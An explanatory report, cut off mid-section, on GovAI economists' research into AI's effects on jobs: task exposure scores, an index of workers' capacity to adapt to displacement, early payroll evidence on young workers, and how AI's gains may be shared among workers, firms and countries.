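# GovAI's research on AI and the labor market: exposure, displacement, shared gains and policy advice

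## GovAI's economists and the exposure measure they start from

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organization that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. It began around 2016 and now works in the United States and Britain. Most of its researchers study the risks of AI systems and the regulation of the companies that build them, but a small group of economists studies how AI may affect jobs. They ask which occupations AI could change, which workers would have the most trouble finding new work, who would receive the economic gains, and what governments should do. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the economics of AI as one of six research areas. The whole research team grew from 11 people to 17 in 2025.

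### The researchers

Sam Manning, a senior research fellow at GovAI, has co-written much of this work. Manning studied development economics at the University of San Francisco and, according to GovAI, worked on a randomized trial of guaranteed income (regular cash payments) in the United States. Manning then did research at OpenAI before joining GovAI. As of 2026, Manning is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank.

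GovAI's team page for November 2026 lists several other economists. Bharat Chandar, a research fellow, is a labor economist who worked at Uber before taking a doctorate at Stanford. He also has a post at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and his study of payroll records for early signs of AI's effect on entry-level jobs comes from that lab, not from GovAI. Karthik Tadepalli, who has a doctorate from Berkeley, works for GovAI on economic tests of AI models and on growth in developing countries. Cheryl Wu, a doctoral candidate at Yale, studies the economics of AI and competition between the United States and China. Tomás Aguirre, who trained at the University of São Paulo, built an index of workers' adaptive capacity with Manning and is also an affiliate of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The page also lists Arjun Ramani and Pablo Villalobos but doesn't give their fields. Anton Korinek is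 not on the page, though his own website still called him GovAI's Economics of AI Lead in May 2026. The Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia lists him as a professor and the director of an initiative on the economics of transformative AI.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology and work usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a new machine or program rarely takes over everything a worker does. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version of this framework that most research on AI now uses. It separates three effects of a new technology on the demand for labor.

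An insurance clerk reads claims, writes letters and telephones customers. If software starts to write the letters, the insurer needs fewer hours of clerical work for each claim, which economists call the displacement effect. But each claim now costs less to handle, so the insurer can lower its prices and sell more policies, which brings in more claims and more telephone calls for clerks to make. This is the productivity effect. The software may also create new work, such as checking its letters for errors or dealing with customers who dispute them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the return of labor through such new tasks reinstatement. Whether the insurer ends up with more clerks or fewer depends on the relative size of the three effects, which nobody can work out from a list of the clerk's tasks.

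The list is still a useful starting point, because anyone estimating displacement or productivity gains first has to know which tasks the technology can speed up. Manning helped produce the most widely used measure of this for language models.

### How "GPTs are GPTs" rates a task

Tyna Eloundou, Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock released the paper as a preprint in March 2023 and published a version in *Science* in 2024. Manning was then at OpenAI and OpenResearch, so the paper is not GovAI research, but GovAI's economists have since built on it. The title, "GPTs are GPTs", is a pun. A GPT is a generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of large language model (LLM) behind ChatGPT. Economists also use GPT to mean a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, which spreads through the whole economy and sets off further inventions.

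Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Their edition covers 1,016 occupations, 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader "detailed work activities" that recur across occupations. For each task, they asked whether an LLM, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs by at least half with the same quality. They counted quality as the same if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. They acknowledged that the one-half threshold was somewhat arbitrary, but chose a high one because they expected real savings to fall short of their estimates.

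Raters then gave each task one of these labels:

- E0, no exposure: an LLM would not halve the time, or would lower the quality. Tasks that need hands or a lot of contact in person belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: an LLM in a simple chat window would halve the time. Translating a text and summarizing a document of medium length are examples.
- E2, exposure through added software: the LLM alone would not halve the time, but one can easily imagine software built on it that would, such as a program that searches a company's own records.

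The researchers used a further label, E3, for tasks that needed the ability to handle images, and merged it with E2 in their analysis. They told raters to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. Their worked examples show how much judgment the labels required. They labeled prescribing allergy medicine E2 because a model can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription, but a doctor still has to decide. They also labeled negotiating a contract E2, noting that many people would have to adopt new tools first.

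Both people and GPT-4 did the rating. The researchers labeled the activities that clearly involved physical work, and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models labeled the rest. The human raters mostly worked on the broader activities and often did not know which occupation they were rating. This caused some obvious errors, since carrying out a financial transaction can mean working as a casino cashier at a window or as an online merchant at a computer. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation, using a prompt that the researchers had adjusted until its labels agreed better with a sample of human ones.

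People and GPT-4 agreed only weakly on which tasks were directly exposed (E1), meaning that a chat window was enough for the work. They gave the same answer 80.8% of the time, but each labeled only about 15% of tasks E1, so two raters assigning the label at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The published percentages imply that both chose E1 for about 5% of tasks, or a fifth of those that either of them labeled E1. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22. They agreed more on the simpler question of whether a task had any exposure at all, where the correlation was 0.65.

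### From labels to scores

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, and the difficulty is how to count the E2 tasks, which depend on software that may not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues calculated the score in three ways. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds half of the E2 tasks, and zeta adds all of them:

alpha = E1  
beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2  
zeta = E1 + E2

Suppose a job has ten tasks of equal weight, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0. Alpha is 0.3, beta is 0.3 plus half of 0.4, or 0.5, and zeta is 0.7. The share of the job's tasks counted as exposed is therefore less than a third or more than two thirds, depending on how much credit one gives to future software. Jobs with the same beta can also differ. A job with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks scores 0.5, and so does a job with ten E2 tasks. Workers could feel the effects at once in the first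 job, while the second might not change for years.

These numbers measure how many tasks are exposed, not how much working time AI would save. If the ten tasks take equal time and AI exactly halves the time for each exposed one, the worker saves 15% of the day by the alpha count and 35% by the zeta count.

The table sets the invented job beside the averages that Eloundou and colleagues found.

| Score | Invented job | Average across all tasks, human ratings | Average across all tasks, GPT-4 ratings | Occupations at least half exposed, human ratings |
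|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| Beta | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 21.6% |
| Zeta | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 47.3% |

### What the ratings showed in 2023

The best-known results use beta. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. An LLM alone could greatly speed up roughly 15% of all tasks, and an LLM with software built on top of it could do so for between 47% and 56%. The *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* reports that LLMs with only a simple interface could affect more than half of the tasks in roughly 1.8% of jobs, and that this share rises to just over 46% when existing and likely software is included.

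Exposure tended to rise with pay and education, whereas earlier waves of automation had mostly hit routine work. In jobs that need two to four years of preparation, 34.5% of workers were in occupations with a beta above one half, compared with zero in jobs that need almost no preparation. Survey researchers, writers and interpreters came near the top of the human ratings, while 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks. Occupations that rely on writing and programming scored higher, and those that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower.

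The figures are estimates, by a small group of raters and an early version of GPT-4, of what the models of early 2023 could do or would soon do with help. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast how fast anyone would adopt the models.

### Why exposure is not displacement

Displacement here means that workers lose their jobs against their will because AI does the work. Exposure means only that AI could make some of their tasks much faster. Suppose AI halves the time a translation takes. If lower prices lead clients to order twice as many translations, translators work as many hours as before. If orders barely change, their hours fall by nearly half. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues said they did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. They also left out cost, regulation and whether customers would trust the result, any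 of which can keep a firm from using a tool that works.

The measure itself has other weaknesses. The researchers found that weighting tasks by importance changed the results little overall, but they acknowledged that leaving importance out gave some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. The measure also assumes that a list of tasks describes a job. If much of the work consists of things no list contains, such as knowing whom to ask or when to worry, the analysis would be largely invalid by the researchers' own account.

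*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) describes a related problem with averaging tasks. An average treats each task as a separate contribution to output, but tasks often depend on one another. If a manager must check each report before it goes out, and checking takes as long as before, faster drafting produces a longer queue for checking and few extra finished reports. So two occupations with the same score can fare quite differently.

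Experiments can check the raters' guesses. In 2025, a team that included GovAI researchers ran a randomized trial of newer AI tools in legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks they tested. If productivity here means output per hour, halving the time for a task is a 100% gain, so some of these tasks would have passed the 2023 test and others would have failed it despite becoming much faster.

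### How far the models have moved

In 2023 the raters imagined a model that could read 2,000 words and could not look anything up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress since then with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results for public models in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In METR's original results the horizon had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

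Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and notes that AI agents did worse on messier ones. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend in METR's results is therefore weak evidence about nursing or management, but it does show that the 2023 labels describe a much weaker technology than today's, especially for programming and similar work.

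In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), researchers had current models rate the tasks again, this time giving them news and research about AI and information on each job's conditions. Far fewer tasks were labeled E2 or E3 than in 2023. Some moved up to E1 because ordinary AI systems can now browse the web and use other programs without special software. The share labeled E0 also grew, because the models had to consider physical and in-person demands and were less likely to label doubtful cases as exposed.

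Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much such choices matter. They had seven openly available models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, then weighted the models' answers to fit records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The new index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when E2 got half credit, as in beta, but more when only E1 got credit, as in alpha. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that how much credit E2 deserves cannot be settled with data, because it is a decision about how far to count software that nobody has built. Their index also depends partly on the 2023 ratings, because the Claude records they used register a task only if those ratings had already given it some exposure.

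Exposure scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Yin and colleagues applied the original 2023 rubric with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. That gap is larger than most of the differences between occupations that policymakers would want to act on, so a job's score deserves little trust unless several raters agree on it.

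Some newer estimates drop the yes-or-no test. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) breaks each task into steps, simulates a worker doing them with AI, and adds up the minutes saved. The simulation predicted time savings of at least 25% for 1,478 (73%) of the 2,017 tasks for which people already made some use of Claude. Many other tasks with large predicted savings showed little or no use, which could mean that firms are slow to adopt AI, that they use other products, or that the simulation overestimates the savings. In the spring of 2026, Aguirre was also working with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford on open estimates of exposure and time savings.

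Lund and colleagues found that most studies written for policymakers, including Manning's later work, still use the 2023 scores.

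## Which workers would cope worst with losing a job to AI

Exposure scores do not measure how well a worker would cope with losing a job. Someone with a year's savings and widely useful skills can take time to find good work, while someone with neither may have to accept the first offer. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) tried to measure this difference with an adaptive capacity index they built at GovAI. The index estimates how well workers in each US occupation could get through a job loss and find new work with limited harm to themselves. They count an occupation as vulnerable if it is in the top quarter of the workforce for exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

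### The four components

Manning and Aguirre chose the components from studies of people who had lost their jobs, and kept to what national data could measure.

Savings let people pay their bills while they look for work. The index uses net liquid wealth, which is total wealth minus unsecured debt and any stake in a home, business or vehicle. Manning and Aguirre take the median for each occupation from a Census Bureau survey and use its logarithm, so going from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000. The research they cite mainly supports the idea that savings protect people from hardship. Severance pay and longer unemployment benefits give people more time to search, but most studies find little effect on their next wage.

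Older people retrain, move and change occupation less often after a job loss. In a US study by Farber, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. The index therefore includes the share of an occupation's workers aged 55 or over, and a larger share lowers the score.

Displaced workers also do better where there are more jobs nearby. In Sweden, those in thinly populated areas lost much more income than those in dense ones, even after researchers allowed for differences between the workers and their workplaces. For each occupation, Manning and Aguirre calculate the average density of employment (the logarithm of workers per square mile) across the metropolitan areas where people in that occupation work, counting all local jobs and not only those in the occupation.

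The remaining component is skill transferability, or how well a worker's skills fit other jobs. An earlier study found that a rise of 10 percentage points in transferability went with earnings losses 1% to 4% smaller. Manning and Aguirre take O\*NET's ratings of how important each skill and activity is to an occupation and convert them to percentiles. They then compare each pair of occupations using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when both rely on the same skills in similar proportions. The transferability T of occupation i is a weighted average of its similarity to every occupation j:

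T(i) = Σ [employment(j) × similarity(i, j) × (1 + growth(j))] ÷ Σ [employment(j) × (1 + growth(j))]

Growth is the change in employment that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects from 2024 to 2034. Suppose a worker could move to only two occupations, each with a million workers. One has a similarity of 0.9 and is projected to shrink by 10%, and the other has a similarity of 0.6 and is projected to grow by 10%. Transferability is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.1) ÷ (0.9 + 1.1), or 0.735. Without the adjustment for growth, it would be 0.75.

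The formula doesn't account for pay or skill level, so a move to a lower-paid or less skilled job counts as much as a move to a better-paid or more skilled one if the skills are equally similar. But Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that displaced workers who move into less demanding occupations permanently lose earnings.

### From four numbers to one score

The components are measured in dollars, percentages and densities, so Manning and Aguirre put them on a common scale before averaging them. They first limit the effect of extreme values by replacing anything below the 1st percentile or above the 99th with the value at that percentile. They then convert each component to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, with larger occupations counting for more.

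In an invented occupation, 30% of workers are 55 or over. If the average is 24% and the standard deviation is 10 points, the z-score is 0.6. A large share of older workers is a disadvantage, so this counts as −0.6. If the other z-scores are −0.8 for wealth, −0.4 for transferability and +0.2 for density, the equally weighted average of the four components is (−0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6) ÷ 4, or −0.4.

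The last step converts this average to a percentile. If occupations with lower averages employ 22% of workers, the invented occupation scores about 0.22, which puts it in the bottom quarter. Because the score is only a ranking, it would hardly change if everyone's savings doubled, and about a quarter of workers would still be in the bottom quarter.

### How many workers are vulnerable

In the January 2026 working paper, exposure and adaptive capacity had a correlation of 0.50, so workers in more exposed occupations tended to be better able to cope. Wealth contributed most to this, with a correlation of 0.59 with exposure, followed by density (0.43) and transferability (0.23). Workers in exposed occupations were also slightly older, which weakened the overall correlation.

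Manning and Aguirre later published the study as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with different figures.

| | Working paper, January 2026 | Published chapter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations covered | 356 | 300 |
| Share of US workforce covered | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Workers in the top quarter for exposure | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| Of these, workers with above-median adaptive capacity | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
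| Vulnerable workers | 6.1 million (4.2%) | 3.3 million (2.5%) |

The chapter is the published version, so its figure of 3.3 million vulnerable workers is the one to use. Its abstract doesn't explain why this is little more than half the earlier figure. Part of the reason may be that a few large occupations were close to the cutoff. In the January version, ten occupations made up the whole 6.1 million. General office clerks accounted for 2.5 million of these, and their score was 0.22, just below the cutoff of 0.25. Removing some occupations changes the rank of the rest, so a small shift could have moved office clerks out of the vulnerable group and accounted for most of the difference. This is a guess, but a total that depends so heavily on one occupation is not very precise.

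In both versions, about 70% of highly exposed workers have above-median adaptive capacity, and the vulnerable minority mostly do clerical and administrative work. In the January paper, the 1.7 million general secretaries and administrative assistants had 59% of their tasks exposed and an adaptive capacity of 0.14. The 111,000 web and digital interface designers had more of their tasks exposed, at 68%, but their adaptive capacity rounded to 1.00, the top of the scale. Accountants and computer programmers are well paid, but their adaptive capacity ranked only moderately among exposed occupations because of specialized skills or an older workforce.

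Manning and Aguirre also mapped where people work in the occupations that the January version classed as vulnerable. Across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, these occupations made up 3.9% of local employment on average, with a range of 2.4% to 6.9%. The share was highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. It was 2.9% in San Jose and 3.1% in Seattle. Most areas differed only modestly, with nine in ten between 3.1% and 5.2%. Large cities still had the largest number of vulnerable workers.

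The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a companion report, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It found that 86% of the vulnerable workers were women. That percentage refers to the 6.1 million workers in the January version, not the 3.3 million in the chapter.

### Weak points of the index

The index weights savings, skills, place and age equally, but nobody has shown that they matter equally after a job loss. In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, which commented on an earlier draft, Papanikolaou (2025) recommended basing the weights on evidence of how much each component protects workers. He also suggested a version that includes housing wealth, because a home is the main form of saving for many households. When Manning and Aguirre tried other weights and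 other measures of age and skills, the correlation remained positive and the vulnerable workers were still mostly clerical. The scores of individual occupations are less stable, as Manning and colleagues acknowledge, so the index is better evidence about clerical work in general than about whether payroll clerks are worse off than tax preparers.

An occupation's average also doesn't show the large differences between its workers. The Brookings report compares two computer network architects. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked in several industries, while the other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both get the same high score. Some averages are also based on limited data. An occupation needed only 15 respondents in the wealth survey to be included, and about 15% of occupations had no skill ratings, so Manning and Aguirre estimated them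 from similar occupations.

The most serious problem is that the evidence behind the index comes mainly from ordinary job losses, in which one employer closes or cuts staff while similar work continues elsewhere. A secretary who loses a job this way can apply to be a receptionist or an office clerk. But those occupations are also highly exposed to AI, and if AI reduced hiring in all of them at once, secretaries, receptionists and clerks would compete for the remaining jobs. The transferability formula counts similar skills as an advantage even when AI threatens both occupations, unless the official growth projections already reflect that threat. Manning and Aguirre accept that the index may be a poor guide if AI makes whole sets of skills redundant. Workers who score well now because their skills fit many office jobs could then lose most of that advantage.

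Papanikolaou's main objection was that exposure need not lead to displacement, and that displacement can also happen in a growing occupation. Papanikolaou and colleagues studied earnings from 1980 to 2010 and found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation still slightly reduced the earnings of people already in it, while new entrants gained. A count of jobs in each occupation would not show those losses.

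### Whether exposed workers have lost jobs so far

The best-known evidence comes from the Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The study followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's beta exposure scores.

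They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% is the shortfall relative to other young workers, since employment in the exposed jobs ended at 89% of its starting level and would have reached 110% if it had kept pace. Almost half of that shortfall reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

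The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers left or lost jobs less often than before, and this was at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Because people soon grow out of the 22-to-25 age group, it shrinks if firms hire fewer replacements, even when nobody is dismissed. The study is therefore evidence of fewer openings, not displacement. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks outright, and did not appear consistently where they used it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

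The headline number has changed between versions, partly because the gap has grown and partly because the method changed. The first version reported a 13% relative decline with data to July 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16% that November. Both estimates adjusted for events at each firm, but the 19% in the August 2026 revision comes from the simpler comparison. That comparison would have given 15% in July 2025, so the gap grew by about 4 points in just under a year. Stanford and ADP now track the results on a public dashboard, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *'It's not going away'*.

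Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 points behind employment in the least exposed fifth. They do not present this gap as an effect of AI. It halved to 9 points when they allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education could be a rival explanation, for example if the pandemic damaged students' learning. But the link with education could also reflect AI's effect, since language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach.

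The timing is ambiguous too. Exposed occupations improved their position early in the pandemic, then began to decline well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By that month they were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019, but they then fell about 17 points further. The end of a pandemic boom can explain the return to normal but not the later decline.

From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau, and the 2 points could be due to chance. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services and differed most for education, health and public administration. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole economy, though the agreement in office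 industries suggests that the pattern isn't limited to ADP's customers.

### The contrary evidence

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, uses job advertisements instead of payrolls. It reports that advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall behind others before ChatGPT's release and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior jobs did not fall faster than those for senior ones. This conflicts with the payroll study, in which the gap kept growing and affected mainly young workers. Advertisements are a less direct measure, because firms can post jobs they never fill, but if AI had affected junior hiring, they should show some sign of it.

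Another New York Fed analysis, published on Liberty Street Economics in June 2026, attributes 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates to remote work, which makes new staff harder to train, rather than to generative AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work in their own data, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. Exposed young workers also fell behind in jobs that people cannot do from home.

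Household surveys show little sign so far that AI has raised unemployment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even counting people who wanted a job but were not searching. These results don't rule out the payroll finding, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop still counts as employed. The Dallas Fed did find a small shift of that kind in survey data. The share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in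 the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

Denmark has better data on which firms use AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment growth at firms that first used AI in 2023 with those firms' earlier growth and with growth at firms that had not adopted it. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11% behind. All of the gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less rather than laying people off. Employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others. This is stronger evidence for an AI effect than exposure scores can provide, although firms that expect to grow slowly may also be quicker to adopt AI. The effect was too small to show up in Danish employment as a whole.

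### Older workers in the index, younger workers in the data

The adaptive capacity index gives lower scores to occupations with many workers over 55, but the clearest drop in employment so far is among people under 26. This is partly because the two studies measure different things. Manning and Aguirre estimate how hard it would be to recover from losing a job, which is harder on average for older workers. In the payroll study, employment fell among young people mostly because firms hired fewer of them. The index doesn't capture this because it covers only people already in an occupation.

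The Brookings report lists software developers among the workers well placed to cope with losing a job, because they have good pay, savings and varied skills. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young workers in the same occupation has fallen. A graduate looking for a first programming job has none of the savings that an established developer has built up, so the occupation's high score is a poor guide to that graduate's prospects.

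Age may also be a poor guide to the cost of displacement. Manning and Aguirre cite research finding that the costs are highest for the youngest and oldest workers, and they note that a small loss of pay early in a career can add up over decades. They tested versions of the index that include the share of workers under 25, but their main version includes only the share aged 55 or over.

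## How AI's gains might be divided among workers, firms and countries

When AI lets a worker do more in an hour, the gain may go to the worker as higher pay, to the employer as profit, to customers as lower prices, or to the company that supplies the AI. GovAI's economists have measured some of these gains and estimated which firms could see the largest. Their work on who will receive the gains relies more on argument, because most of them have yet to arrive.

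### Gains in legal work

Their most direct measurement is the legal trial mentioned earlier, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). Upper-level law students did six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with no AI, assigned at random. One tool, Vincent AI, is a product for lawyers that looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them (retrieval-augmented generation). The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, is a 2024 reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

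Students with AI were more productive on five of the six tasks. In the working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the significant gains were 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The journal version gives a narrower range of 50% to 130% for the two tools together. The gains were especially large on complex tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit).

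Both tools also improved the quality of the work, an effect that studies of older models such as GPT-4 had generally not found. Students using o1-preview analyzed problems in more depth but also handed in some "hallucinations", such as facts or cases the model had made up. Students using Vincent made about as many such errors as students without AI.

Two law firms and two law schools funded the study by Schwarcz and colleagues. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent, gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the study. The results may understate what AI can do for these tasks today, since both tools date from 2024. But the participants were students doing set exercises. Practicing lawyers also spend time on clients, negotiations and court appearances, so a law firm's total output would probably rise by less.

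### Which firms could gain

In *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, Labaschin, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of each firm's work LLMs could speed up. A firm's score is the average of the 2023 study's exposure scores for its occupations, weighted by the number of employees in each. The employee counts came from the data company Revelio Labs. For example, a firm with 60 clerks (score 0.6) and 40 warehouse workers (score 0.1) would score (60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1) ÷ 100, or 0.4.

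The sample covered 7,894 publicly traded U.S. firms. In the average firm, an LLM alone could at least halve the time for 17% of workers' tasks. The figure rises to 47% with partial integration of LLMs into other software, and to 77% with full integration. The 47% is a beta score, which gives half credit to tasks that need added software and does not measure how far firms have already integrated LLMs.

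Firms with more technology workers and more employees with AI skills had higher scores. But scores differed more between levels of software integration than between firms at the same level, so how far a firm builds LLMs into its systems may matter more than which occupations its workers have.

The method assumes that people in the same occupation do the same tasks at every firm. It also can't predict profits. If only one insurer can process claims at half the cost, it can keep most of the savings, but if its competitors can do the same, they may all have to pass the savings on to customers.

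### How the gains could affect inequality

In *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, Manning (2024) warned against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from studies of single occupations. Several such studies, covering lawyers, programmers, consultants and customer service agents, found that the least skilled or least experienced workers gained most from AI. In one, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer service agents at a software company became 14% more productive on average with a tool built on an OpenAI model, and novices gained much more. MIT economist David Autor has used such results to argue that AI could raise middle-class wages. The averages from the legal trial do not show whether weaker students gained more than stronger ones.

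Manning replies that AI can narrow gaps within an occupation while widening them between occupations. Apart from customer service agents, most of the workers in these studies were already well paid. When Manning plotted exposure against wages for all US occupations, the potential productivity gains peaked at about $90,000 a year and stayed high for people earning more. People who work at a computer can start using an LLM right away, while cleaners and farmworkers have little use for one on the job.

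Suppose a senior lawyer earns $200,000, a junior lawyer $80,000 and a cleaner $35,000. AI makes the senior lawyer 10% more productive and the junior lawyer 30%, but doesn't change the cleaner's productivity. If pay rises in line with productivity, the senior lawyer will earn 2.1 times as much as the junior lawyer, down from 2.5 times, while the junior lawyer will earn 3 times as much as the cleaner, up from 2.3 times.

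Newer data on who uses AI fit Manning's argument. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a US Federal Reserve governor, cites a survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no education beyond high school. Workers who use AI don't necessarily earn more from it, though, and the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that base pay had hardly changed.

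**Demand for labor.** The workers who gain most from AI at first could later lose their jobs. As AI improves, customer service agents may mostly handle the cases it can't resolve. Unless customers want much more service, the company then needs fewer agents, and Manning expects it to keep the experienced ones. Workers also earn less for a skill that AI can supply cheaply. Manning gives the example of Klarna, a Swedish finance company that laid off 700 employees and about a year later reported that its AI system was doing the work of 700 agents. This is weak evidence of displacement, because the layoffs came first.

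So far, the clearest sign of lost work is the drop in hiring of young people described earlier. Many of them have been to college, so the losses do not fall mainly on the lowest paid. AI could even reduce wage inequality if it replaced enough highly paid workers. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studies this possibility with a task-based model and household data. In the model, firms adopt much more AI when they can choose how much to use, because automating highly paid tasks saves them the most money.

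ITIF's *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026), from a technology policy think tank in Washington, disputes Manning's article among others. ITIF argues that automation lowers prices, so people have more money to spend on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. It also argues that robots won't replace nurses, plumbers or carpenters. These arguments give good reason to doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will increase inequality, since a displaced office clerk can't quickly become a nurse. Manning also questions whether new jobs will always appear, because AI companies are trying to build systems that could do the new work too.

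**Labor and capital.** Suppose a company has annual sales of $10 million, pays $6 million in wages and keeps $4 million as profit. It then replaces half its staff with an AI service that costs $1 million a year. Wages fall to $3 million and profit rises to $6 million, so labor's share of sales drops from 60% to 30%. Competition might then force the company to cut its prices, which would shift some of the profit to customers.

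Of the changes Manning describes, this one would probably widen inequality most, because people own wealth much more unequally than they earn wages. According to Barr, the poorer half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, while the richest tenth hold 59%. The change could even undo any reduction in inequality from replacing highly paid workers, since many of them own shares and would receive part of the higher profits. Barr also describes a possible scenario, not a forecast, in which a few AI companies dominate the market because large ones have more data and computing power and can use their own AI to develop better models. They would then have less need to lower their prices.

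### Sharing the gains between countries

Income could shift in a similar way between countries. Many poorer countries attract business with low wages, an advantage that shrinks if AI can do the work for less. The profits may go mostly to the few countries with leading AI companies. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) examine what governments and companies could do about this. They use "benefit sharing" to mean deliberate efforts to help people in other countries get AI's economic and social benefits sooner.

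Supporters of benefit sharing have different goals. Some hope to speed up growth in poorer countries and help workers whose jobs AI automates. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves instead of depending on foreign companies. The United States and China may also use benefit sharing to win allies and customers, or to persuade other countries to accept safety rules. These goals can conflict. For example, if a country gets cheap computing power on the condition that it uses only American cloud services, the United States gains influence by making that country more dependent on American companies.

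Dennis and colleagues group the options by what is shared.

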